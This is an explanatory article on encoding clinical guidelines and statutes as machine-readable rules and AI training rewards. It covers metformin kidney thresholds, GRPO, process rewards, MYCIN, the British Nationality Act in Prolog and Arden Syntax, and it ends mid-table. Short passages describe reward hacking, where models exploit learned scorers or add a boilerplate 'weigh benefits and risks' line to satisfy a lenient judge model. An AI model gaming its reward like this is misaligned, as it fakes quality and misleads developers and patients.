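# Encoding professional standards into machine-readable rules for AI training signals

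## How a published standard becomes a training reward

Professions and public authorities publish standards of good practice, such as clinical guidelines, criteria for when a scan or an operation is appropriate, and statutes. For about fifty years, doctors, lawyers and programmers have tried to rewrite these texts as rules that a computer can run. Since 2022, people who train language models have also used such rules, along with checklists written by professionals, to score a model's answers during training, so that the model learns to give answers that score well. Turning a published text into a score takes several steps, and the main question is what part of a competent professional's judgment is lost at each one.

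### Three clauses about one drug

Metformin is a common tablet for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear it from the body, and when they work badly the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a potentially deadly excess of lactic acid in the blood. Prescribers therefore check the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from a blood test and facts such as age and sex, and a lower number means worse kidney function.

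The US Food and Drug Administration regulates what metformin's label must contain, and a safety communication from the FDA (2016) set the kidney limits that still apply. The communication contraindicates metformin in patients with an eGFR below 30 and advises against starting it in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of a patient already taking metformin falls below 45, the prescriber should assess the benefits and risks of continuing. A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026), a label that took effect in February 2026, contains the same three rules.

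A programmer can write them down in a few minutes:

```
def metformin_advice(egfr, taking_metformin):
    if egfr < 30:
        return "do not use"
    if egfr < 45 and not taking_metformin:
        return "do not start"
    if egfr < 45 and taking_metformin:
        return "assess benefits and risks"
    return "none of the three clauses applies"
```

The first branch is finished. The second is nearly finished, but "not recommended" is weaker than a contraindication, so the programmer has to decide whether the software blocks the prescription or only shows a warning. The third branch's condition is as exact as the others, so the software can identify the patients it covers, but its action requires a doctor to weigh the decision, which the software cannot do.

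The metformin label lists factors that raise the risk of lactic acidosis, among them age, heavy drinking, liver disease, acute heart failure, surgery and certain other drugs. It gives no weights for these factors and no method for comparing them with the drug's benefit to a patient's blood sugar. Doctors rely partly on tacit judgment, the considerations that professionals use but have not written down. ADCES's *Metformin and Renal Function* (2016), a note for diabetes educators, says that for patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45 the options are to halve the dose, monitor the kidneys more closely or stop the drug, "depending on the individual." Silvio Inzucchi of Yale, one of the doctors who had pressed the FDA to revise its limits, had halved the dose in such patients for several years and wished that the FDA had recommended it, according to diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million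 More People*. A programmer could complete the function by putting "halve the dose" in the third branch, but it would then encode Inzucchi's rule rather than the FDA's.

### The stages of conversion

Turning a standard into a reward takes six stages in any profession. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes a collection of clinical guidelines through all six, using language models for most of the reading, so its pipeline supplies further examples alongside the metformin one.

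Someone first has to choose the recommendations, the single statements that tell a clinician what to do for whom. Shen and colleagues had a language model extract the patients, condition, action, any exceptions and evidence grade for each candidate recommendation. They kept only candidates that described a concrete clinical action and fit the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which programmers call a condition-action rule. The metformin clause about an eGFR below 30 would pass this filter, but the clause about benefits and risks might well be discarded, and nothing in the later steps would then show that it had existed.

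Vague words are the next problem. Under the metformin label, the prescriber should restart the drug after certain scans that use an injected contrast dye if kidney function is "stable". The label gives no margin for "stable", so the programmer must invent one. Legal philosophers call this feature of general words open texture. Even figures can be inconsistent. The full warning on lactic acidosis lists "age 65 years old or greater" as a risk factor, while the summary at the head of the same label has "age >65 years old". No doctor would treat a patient differently because of this, but a program needs a rule for whether a patient of exactly 65 has the risk factor.

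With the terms fixed, the programmer writes the conditions and actions. Shen and colleagues turn each recommendation into a decision tree in which every fork is a yes-or-no test, such as whether eGFR is below 30, and every branch ends in an output. A language model checks that the conditions are clear and that no branch is missing its output, and the pipeline then compiles the tree into a Python function. These checks are sensible for software, but they also force an answer where a prose standard leaves the question open. The function above permits a new prescription at an eGFR of exactly 45, although a reader could reasonably interpret the label's "between 30 to 45" as advising against it.

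The fourth stage is data binding, which links each term in the rule to the field, code or text in a record that stands for it. For `egfr`, the programmer must choose a formula and decide which reading to use, including whether to use the latest one if the patient was acutely ill that day. The label's kidney clauses do not name a formula, and ADCES told educators to check whether a drug's documents use eGFR or creatinine clearance, another estimate of kidney function. For `taking_metformin`, a search of the medication list for the word "metformin" misses a patient on Janumet or Synjardy, two of the 21 brand names on the FDA's 2016 list. A-S Medication Solutions files the label as structured data, with codes for the tablet's colour, shape and flavour, but the kidney thresholds are in ordinary paragraphs.

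The next step is to decide whether a case satisfies the rule. Comparing 28 with 30 takes no judgment, but a language model answers in prose, which can be harder to check. For example, it might advise holding the metformin until a repeat blood test comes back, and someone has to decide whether that counts as "do not use". Training requires too many of these judgments for people to make them all, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge model, to read each answer and decide whether it meets the criterion. Shen and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by requiring a fixed format from which software can extract the final answer.

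The last step is to convert the verdict into a number. In Shen and colleagues' scheme, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and an answer in an invalid format −1. Other developers add up points from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The third metformin clause causes problems again with either method. If the answer key is "halve the dose", a response that recommends closer monitoring gets no credit, although ADCES lists both options.

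### Training on the number

The number is the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so as to raise it. A widely used algorithm is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, the reward function scores each one, and the algorithm compares every score with the group's average:

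$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its "advantage". Suppose the question concerns a patient with an eGFR of 28, the model writes sixteen answers, and four of them advise against metformin. Those four score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the text of the four correct answers somewhat more probable and the text of the other twelve somewhat less probable. It keeps the change small by capping how much any one update can gain from shifting those probabilities and by penalizing differences from a reference copy of the model. If all sixteen answers score the same, none is above the average and the question contributes nothing.

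Researchers have since proposed many variants of GRPO, but the plain version remains a standard baseline. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports, in one table, average scores across eight maths benchmarks of 34.24 for plain GRPO and 34.23 for the variant Dr.GRPO.

The algorithm receives only sixteen numbers, not the drug label itself, so a mistake from an earlier stage shapes the model as much as a correct rule does. The source of the numbers therefore matters. For mathematics and programming, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used fixed rules: software compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek's team chose not to use a trained neural network to score these tasks because they had seen models exploit such scorers through reward hacking, raising their reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure.

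No fixed rule can determine whether an answer to an ordinary question is helpful, so the team had their earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. It compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order because the model can favour whichever comes first. The team averaged the verdicts, kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference, and trained a scorer on them. They used its scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because they had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

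A judge model that applies a professional standard has the same weakness. Suppose the criterion is that the answer weighs benefits and risks. A lenient judge will give credit for a closing line that merely recommends weighing them, and the model being trained can learn to add that line to everything it writes about metformin.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

The rewards described so far mostly assess the final answer. An outcome reward scores only that answer, while a process reward scores the reasoning steps that led to it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a process reward to a teacher who tells a pupil that the logic broke down at line 3. GRPO works with both types, and *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for each.

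The difference between feedback on answers and feedback on working is easiest to measure in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on primary-school problems and had people check the working. Final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% for a model trained on answers alone and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the best model that had learned directly from final answers alone had a faulty step in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on step-by-step feedback. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both human raters must agree on an error and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

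In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to difficult problems. They trained one scorer on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 100 attempts at each question from recent science and maths exams. The step scorer's pick was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer scorer's. The researchers tested the scorers but did not go on to train a model against them.

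Later work makes process rewards look less necessary, at least where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek's team rewarded the first version of R1 on final answers and format, but left its reasoning unconstrained because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit the model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) takes such results as a sign that the statistical benefits of step-level feedback may be less fundamental than researchers had thought. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a final answer is right, and argues that this can also improve the model's checking of individual steps.

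It is doubtful how far this applies to medicine or law. Uesato and colleagues suggested that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. They also warned that outcome feedback looks better in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, while in other fields bad conduct can help produce a highly rated result. In professional work, a bad decision can also turn out well by luck. Prescribing metformin to a patient with an eGFR of 25 is bad practice even if the patient takes it for a year without harm.

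A profession's written norms appeal to people who train AI because they set out which methods experts endorse, separately from whether one answer turned out right. They also already exist, whereas OpenAI had to pay for its 800,000 labels. In medicine, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) argue in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* that a model can reach the correct answer with a rationale that omits essential evidence or departs from the guideline, and that a reward based only on the answer will not penalize this. Guidelines contain chains of conditions and actions, which provide a standard for judging the steps.

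Two clinicians can reach the same decision by different valid routes, and a reward that compares the model's reasoning with a single reference route penalises the other one. Writing a reward for metformin decisions is harder still, because valid routes can lead to different decisions. Below an eGFR of 45, the FDA endorses weighing the benefits and risks for the patient, so whoever writes the reward has to define good weighing in cases where two good doctors would prescribe differently.

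## Tacit knowledge, open-textured law and the first expert systems, 1958 to 1986

Two arguments from around 1960 suggest that asking two good doctors how they weigh the risks of metformin, and writing down their answers, will not resolve a disagreement between them, or at least that nobody will ever finish the job. One argument is about what experts know, and the other is about how much can be settled in words.

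### What experts cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know things they cannot fully explain. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if she believes a wrong theory of it. She relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and rides worse if she attends to the acts themselves. Polanyi thought recognition works the same way. We know a friend's face at a glance, but any description we could give would also fit millions of other people. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students cannot use the lists until they have learned to apply them at the bedside, and doctors keep getting better at diagnosis with practice.

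Polanyi granted that researchers who film and analyse a skill can identify some of the acts that make it up. But he replied that the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study, and that someone who learns the separate acts still has to discover how to combine them. He also considered the objection that teachers do pass skills on. He replied that, to the extent that a lesson depends on the pupil's intelligent effort, the teacher has not defined what the pupil must do. This matters for programming because the computers of the following decades could not make that effort.

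### What general words cannot settle

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Deduction cannot settle the cases in the penumbra, because someone must first decide whether roller skates, for example, count as vehicles. Hart thought such decisions could still be rational, but the reasons for them had to come from somewhere other than deduction, such as an idea of what the law ought to be. He later adopted the term "open texture" for this feature of rules.

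Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) with the example of a working military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller largely accepted the penumbra and used the truck to challenge the core. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. Fuller's truck is harder for a programmer to handle than Hart's roller skates. A program can mark "vehicle" as a vague word and ask the user about roller skates, but nothing about the word would prompt it to ask about a truck.

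People often merge three separate claims when they say that expertise resists rules:

- Nobody has written the knowledge down. The metformin label gives no weights for its risk factors, but a panel of doctors might be able to agree on some.
- Nobody can write the knowledge down, because the experts themselves have no access to it. This is the cyclist's position.
- No finite set of rules settles every case. A town council could record every thought it had ever had about its park and still have no answer about a machine that someone invents next year.

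These problems need different remedies. Interviews can fix an omission. If experts cannot state what they know, someone has to study their behaviour from outside, as Polanyi allowed, and accept an incomplete result. Cases that the rules leave open need a person with the authority to decide them, however articulate the rule-writers were.

### How MYCIN stored expertise

During the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built a program that made the practical case for rules. MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. It was an early expert system, meaning a program that applies rules its builders have obtained from specialists. One of its rules for blood infections runs roughly as follows:

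```
IF   the infection is a primary bacteremia
AND  the culture came from a normally sterile site
AND  the bacteria probably entered through the gut
THEN the organism is Bacteroides   (certainty 0.7)
```

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The specialists supplied it from experience, and it was not a measured probability.

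MYCIN worked backwards. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that ended in an identity and then tried to establish their conditions, either from other rules or by asking the doctor. Suppose the doctor is sure of the first two conditions and gives the third a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN takes the weakest condition, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.7, which gives 0.56 for *Bacteroides*. Another rule supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.6 if the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard stain) and grows without oxygen. If the laboratory is sure of all three, MYCIN combines the two pieces of evidence:

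$$0.56 + 0.6 \times (1 - 0.56) = 0.824$$

More support moves the total towards 1 but never past it. A specialist could use a certainty factor to state a tendency without listing every exception. The number records how strongly the specialist held the opinion, but not any exceptions they had in mind.

### The blinded test of 1979

An earlier test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the raters were not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatments. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore designed a blinded test on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases from a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious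 disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

Eight specialists from other institutions then chose their own treatment for each case and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. They gave 800 ratings in total, 80 for each prescriber.

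| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

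Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN received a higher rating than any of the nine human prescribers. This is true of the individual ratings, though MYCIN led the best specialist by only 52 acceptable ratings to 50. When they counted the cases in which most raters accepted the prescription, the doctors who had treated the patients tied with MYCIN. Those doctors had prescribed two or three drugs as a precaution in eight of the cases, though one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. MYCIN prescribed drugs more selectively without missing any treatable infection.

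Disagreement among the raters accounts for part of the missing 35%. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the raters. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, so they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, and with ten cases a couple of such disputes can change the ranking.

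The test also began after much of the clinical work was done. Someone had already examined the patients, noticed what mattered and written it up, which takes the bedside skill that Polanyi had in mind. In one case an important clue was purpura, purple spots on the skin caused by bleeding. Yu and colleagues pointed out that MYCIN would have treated the right disease even if the examiner had missed the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid suggested the same disease. The program could therefore work without some findings, but people still had to supply all its information about the patient.

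The raters also did not assess how anyone had reached a prescription, so in the terms used for training rewards, they scored outcomes rather than process. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to its systematic approach, because it retained every rare disease entered into it and checked every risk factor. Doctors do forget rare diseases, so MYCIN may have matched the specialists partly by working differently from them. Its score is therefore not evidence that its rules described their thinking.

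MYCIN received good ratings but, according to Leith's *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), went unused when its developers moved it to the hospital wards. Leith credits Shortliffe with the explanation that experts ignore a tool that does not directly help them work as they wish. Arden Syntax, the format for medical rules that followed in 1989, was more modest and encoded one decision at a time.

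### Are the rules in the expert's head?

Building a system like MYCIN took a lot of specialists' time. Programmers interviewed the specialists, turned their answers into rules and ran the rules on cases. When a specialist objected to a conclusion, the programmers changed or added a rule and tried again. MYCIN's developers planned to judge how complete a set of rules was by counting the counterexamples that still forced changes. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a leading promoter of expert systems, saw turning specialists' knowledge into rules as the field's main obstacle. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck called it "the critical bottleneck", and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

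Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected the assumption behind the word "bottleneck", that experts hold rules which better interviewing or better software could extract faster. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that people follow explicit rules mostly when they are beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a particular speed because her instructor told her to, but an experienced driver responds to a situation by its similarity to others she has met, without consulting a rule. The brothers argued that an expert who has to state rules for a programmer will therefore go back to those she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. They expected programs built on such rules to become competent but not expert.

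Dreyfus's objection differs from Polanyi's. Polanyi's cyclist relies on particulars that she cannot name, but an outside observer might identify some of them. If Dreyfus is right, an observer looking for the expert's rules would find none, although he might still write rules that gave similar answers.

The MYCIN result counts against the brothers' forecast, at least for prescribing from written summaries of meningitis cases, but it doesn't contradict their account of how experts think. A hospital that only wants sound prescriptions can ignore the dispute, but it matters to anyone who wants to grade a doctor's reasoning against the rules. A specialist who recognised the right treatment without going through the rules would lose marks, even though the brothers say this is how experts think.

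### The British Nationality Act as a program

With legislation, someone has already written the rules down. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) quoted Feigenbaum and McCorduck on the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and argued that their project had almost entirely avoided it. The group, which included Robert Kowalski, worked at Imperial College London. Over two months in 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 1981 Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules without expert legal help.

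Under the Act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. The group used Prolog, a programming language based on logic, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and". In standard Prolog notation, their encoding looks roughly like this:

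```
acquires_citizenship(X, Date, section_1_1) :-
    born_in_uk(X),
    born_on(X, Date),
    on_or_after_commencement(Date),
    qualifying_parent(X, Date).

qualifying_parent(X, Date) :-
    parent(Z, X, Date), british_citizen(Z, Date).
qualifying_parent(X, Date) :-
    parent(Z, X, Date), settled_in_uk(Z, Date).
```

Like MYCIN, the program works backwards from the question. In the group's example, a user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen in January 1984. The program asks whether Peter was born in the UK and who his father is, then asks similar questions about the father. The user can type "why" to see the reason for a question and "how" to see the rules behind the answer.

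Even this short clause took several attempts. The first version didn't record when someone became a citizen or under which section. The group had to add both when it reached a later subsection that applies only to people who are not already citizens under the earlier ones. Another section makes some children legitimate when their parents marry, which can change who legally counts as a child's father. "Parent" therefore needed a date as well, and the group had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error for legislation that already exists.

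The group had expected trouble from the Act's vague phrases, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". They chose to assume that each vague condition held and to attach it to the answer, so the program would conclude that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They could instead have added rules of thumb drawn from past cases. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes their approach as bracketing the concept and leaving the user to confirm it. The group treated official discretion in much the same way. One clause permits the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to read twelve months as six years. The program has one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to use this power.

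This is an honest way to handle open texture, because the program shows the user exactly which judgment someone still has to make. A training reward must be a number, so it cannot include a condition such as "if he is of good character".

Exceptions were harder. The program usually handled "not" by treating a statement as false if it could not prove it true, a method called negation as failure. This suits an ordinary exception, where the program assumes that a person is not excluded unless it can show that he is. But the method is safe only when the rules cover every way the statement could be true.

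Negation as failure gives the wrong result for the clause on abandoned babies. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either parent qualified, so it concludes that neither did. It then treats this as showing the contrary and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the clause's intended effect. The group worked around the problem by having the program ask the user for the negative facts once both parents had been identified, but admitted that this was not entirely satisfactory.

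The same work exposed a gap in the Act itself. If the parents turn up later and neither qualified, the grounds for the child's citizenship disappear, and the Act has no provision for this. Sergot and colleagues thought that writing rules in logic could help drafters find such problems before a law takes effect. Governments have returned to that idea since 2018 under the name "rules as code".

### Leith's objection

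Philip Leith, who had begun a doctorate on legal expert systems and lost faith in them, attacked the Imperial College approach in his 1986 article *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. In his 2010 retrospective, he argues that law has no agreed core for a program to encode, because legal positions develop through confrontation. Barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the legal rules. One thought the outcome of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith partly blames Hart's picture of mostly settled rules for making lawyers too ready to believe the programmers.

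The interviews are weaker evidence than they look, since barristers mostly see the cases that people have chosen to fight. A child born in Leeds to two British citizens does not need a barrister, and the program gives the right answer. That case falls within what Hart called the core of a rule, and he wrote that deduction cannot settle the cases outside it.

Leith's complaint about the logic is also only partly justified. The rule he reprints is a first approximation that Sergot and colleagues replaced later in the same article. He accuses them of treating "if" as a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise, but they listed counterfactuals among the things their logic could not adequately express. They also said they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. His criticism is stronger against broader claims that members of the group made elsewhere. He quotes Kowalski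 as saying in 1980 that deduction is the only intelligent way to process information, which cannot be right if Hart's account of the penumbra is correct.

Researchers in the field came to accept much of this. In *Introducing the Logic and Law Corner*, Bench-Capon and Prakken start from the fact that legislators cannot foresee every case, and want a logic for law that can handle exceptions, vagueness and rational disagreement. There is far less evidence on whether the nationality program gave correct advice than there is for MYCIN. Sergot and colleagues tried the program on a limited number of real and imaginary people and reported no comparison with lawyers or immigration officials.

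## Arden Syntax and the guideline languages that followed, 1989 to 2010

MYCIN needed a doctor to sit at a terminal and answer its questions. Other hospital programs of the same period instead checked the electronic record as new results arrived, and sent an alert or a reminder when a simple rule applied. HL7's *Arden FAQ* traces Arden Syntax to programs of this kind, chiefly HELP at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, CARE at the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis and a system at Columbia University's medical center in New York.

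The developers thought the value of these systems lay in their medical rules, but a rule written for one system would not run on another. In 1989 they met at the Arden Homestead in Harriman, New York, to work on a common format, later named the Arden Syntax after the house. The American Society for Testing and Materials published the first version in April 1992, according to *Health Level Seven Arden Syntax, Version 2.5* (2005). Health Level Seven (HL7), which maintains data standards for health care, took over the work in 1998.

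### A module for one decision

An Arden rule comes in a file called a Medical Logic Module, which contains enough knowledge to make a single decision. The file consists of labelled slots. Some are for upkeep, such as the author, the responsible specialist and the date, and others explain the module's purpose to a reader. The slots that run are in a part called "knowledge". This shortened module covers the clause that rules out metformin when the eGFR, the estimate of kidney function, is below 30:

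```
knowledge:
  type: data_driven;;
  data:
    new_egfr  := event {storage of an eGFR result};
    egfr      := read last {eGFR result};
    metformin := read last {active metformin order};
    doctor    := destination {patient's physician};
    ;;
  evoke: new_egfr;;
  logic:
    if metformin is present and egfr < 30 then
      conclude true;
    endif;
    ;;
  action:
    write "Metformin is contraindicated. eGFR: " || egfr
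      at doctor;
    ;;
end:
```

Suppose the laboratory files an eGFR of 28 for a patient who takes metformin. The evoke slot names the event that starts the module, here a new eGFR result. The data slot then fetches the latest eGFR and any active metformin order. The logic slot tests the two conditions and, because both are true, concludes "true", so the action slot runs and sends the doctor a message. If the logic slot does not conclude "true", the module stops without sending anything.

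A rule also sends no message when a value it needs is missing. Arden represents missing data with a special value, null, and comparing null with 30 does not give "true". The doctor therefore gets no message both when the patient's kidneys are fine and when the system cannot find the metformin order. An author who wants to distinguish these cases has to write another test.

A module checks its conditions only when its triggering event occurs. If the eGFR was 28 last month and a doctor prescribes metformin today, the module above does not run, because no new eGFR result has arrived. The clause against starting metformin at an eGFR below 45 needs a module that runs when a doctor enters a prescription. A module for the clause on benefits and risks could only remind the doctor to assess them.

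Arden has some advantages over a general programming language for this work. HL7 says clinicians with little or no programming training should be able to write modules, so the language leaves out many of the complex structures programmers use. Every piece of data also has a clinically significant time, and the standard defines durations such as a month or a year. An author can restrict a rule to results from the past three days, and the phrase will mean the same thing in every hospital that follows the standard.

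Version 2.5 of Arden Syntax requires an author, a purpose and an explanation for each module, but makes citations optional. A valid module can therefore contain a rule with no reference to the published text behind it, which makes it harder to check the module against the guideline it came from.

### The curly braces problem

Everything between curly braces in the module is a placeholder. Arden does not define how to find an eGFR result, because hospitals store results in different databases under different names. One hospital might replace `{eGFR result}` with a query to a table of laboratory results, and another with a code from its 1980s chemistry system. Hospitals can share the logic slot unchanged, but each has to write its own data binding. This became known as the curly braces problem.

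The braces also contain clinical decisions. Each hospital has to decide whether `{active metformin order}` includes combination tablets, prescriptions from a family doctor outside the hospital, or an order that a surgeon suspended yesterday. Two hospitals can therefore run the same logic slot and give different advice about the same patient, and anyone who reviewed only the portable part of the module would think their rules were the same.

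HL7 replies that every way of encoding clinical knowledge has this problem, and that people associate it with Arden because Arden was the only standard. That is fair, and Arden at least marks plainly which parts a hospital has to rewrite. But sharing is limited even in HL7's own description of a compliant system, where a user should be able to take a module from elsewhere, alter the contents of the braces, make "other related adjustments" and run it. Arden also leaves the means of notification to each hospital, so the last placeholder in the data slot could stand for a pager, an inbox or a pop-up window.

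Sources disagree about how widely Arden was used. Mulyar, van der Aalst and Peleg, in *A Pattern-based Analysis of Clinical Computer-Interpretable Guideline Modeling Languages*, describe substantial use in industry, while *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2011) says that Arden was still not widely used after nearly two decades. HL7's July 2013 list names four vendors with Arden products and gives eleven hospitals or health systems as examples, though HL7 warned that the list of sites was dated. Companies had clearly built Arden into commercial software, but that does not show how many hospitals wrote or exchanged modules.

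The ArdenML paper lists four explanations that others had given for the limited use:

- There was no generally available compiler, the software that turns a module into something a computer can run.
- The syntax was complex.
- Hospitals struggled to map their own data to the references in the modules.
- Health care made little use of computerised decision support of any kind.

The complaint about syntax casts doubt on HL7's hope that clinicians would write the modules themselves. The compiler problem looks easier to solve. The ArdenML paper demonstrates one way, which is to convert modules written in XML, a common text format for structured data, into rules for Drools, a general-purpose rule engine. A hospital that used this method would still have to fill in the braces.

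HL7 addressed the braces in Arden's next major version. According to the Australian Digital Health Agency's catalogue entry for the standard, *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems, Edition 3.0* (2023), the main change is new syntax for FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's standard format for health data. A rule writer can now request a laboratory result in a form that any FHIR-based record system should recognise. Edition 3.0 came out in December 2023 with trial status, 34 years after the meeting at the Arden Homestead. FHIR standardises the format of a result, but a hospital may still file eGFR results under a local code, and somebody must decide which prescriptions show that a patient is taking metformin.

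### Guidelines that unfold over weeks

Even with perfect data, a collection of modules is a poor substitute for a guideline. Treating high blood pressure takes months. The doctor starts a drug, waits some weeks, measures again, then raises the dose or adds a second drug. An Arden module makes one decision and ends, so the next module would have to infer from the record that the patient is in the fourth week of a new treatment and has not yet had the follow-up reading. Mulyar and colleagues say that Arden has no mechanism for managing linked modules or the complexity of a multi-step guideline.

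Tu, Campbell and Musen (2003) proposed in *The Structure of Guideline Recommendations* that encoders treat recommendations either as decisions for particular situations or as processes whose activities take place over time. The metformin clause about an eGFR below 30 works as a single decision. An example of a process is a plan to halve the dose, retest in three months and stop the drug if kidney function has declined.

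During the 1990s, several groups designed languages that represented a clinical guideline as a network of tasks, with rules for when each task may start. Researchers call the results task-network models, and three of them became especially well known.

GLIF, the GuideLine Interchange Format, came from InterMed, a collaboration of Stanford, Harvard and Columbia. *The InterMed Approach to Sharable Computer-interpretable Guidelines* (Peleg, Boxwala and colleagues, 2004) recounts that InterMed's main goal was a language that institutions could share. A GLIF guideline looks like a flowchart, with steps for taking actions, making decisions, splitting the path into parallel branches and rejoining them. Another type of step describes the patient's state and can serve as an entry point. If a patient's condition has worsened since the last visit, the doctor can start at the step that matches the new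 condition instead of going back to the beginning.

PROforma builds a guideline from four kinds of task. An action requests something, such as a prescription, and an enquiry requests information. A decision chooses among candidates, and a plan groups other tasks. Each candidate has arguments, which are conditions that count for or against it when they are true. A PROforma author could give the metformin clause on benefits and risks some content, roughly like this:

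```
decision: metformin when eGFR is between 30 and 45
  candidate: continue at half the dose
    for:      metformin controls the blood sugar well
    against:  the patient drinks heavily
  candidate: stop metformin
    for:      eGFR has fallen since the last test
    against:  no other drug suits the patient
```

This sketch comes closer to a doctor's reasoning than an Arden module can, because it sets out considerations on both sides. The author also has to supply a rule for turning the arguments into a recommendation. Suppose the rule counts the arguments for each candidate and subtracts those against it. If a patient meets all four conditions, both candidates score zero and the program recommends neither. The author could break the tie by giving heavy drinking more weight, but the metformin label provides no weights, so the author would have to choose one. PROforma still lets the doctor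 choose a candidate that the program has not recommended.

Asbru represents a guideline as plans arranged over time, each of which may contain smaller plans. The author can state the conditions under which a plan may start, resume, finish or be abandoned, and whether its parts run in sequence, in parallel, in any order or in a repeating cycle. The author can also record what a plan is meant to achieve, which could help a program detect when a doctor who has departed from the prescribed steps is still pursuing the same goal.

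Time limits in Asbru require the author to specify details that a written guideline can leave out. Mulyar and colleagues use the example of a doctor who orders a blood test and a urine test and makes a diagnosis when both results are in. If a plan has to merge whichever of several branches are active, an Asbru author must specify how long it should wait. Results that arrive after the deadline do not count, whereas a doctor following the written guideline would call the laboratory about late results.

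Mulyar and colleagues checked GLIF, PROforma, Asbru and Stanford's EON against 43 patterns for ordering tasks. Two of them, Mulyar and van der Aalst, had helped collect the patterns, mainly from business software. The developers of all four languages reviewed the analysis before submission.

| Language | Building blocks | How it handles a choice | Patterns directly supported (of 43) |
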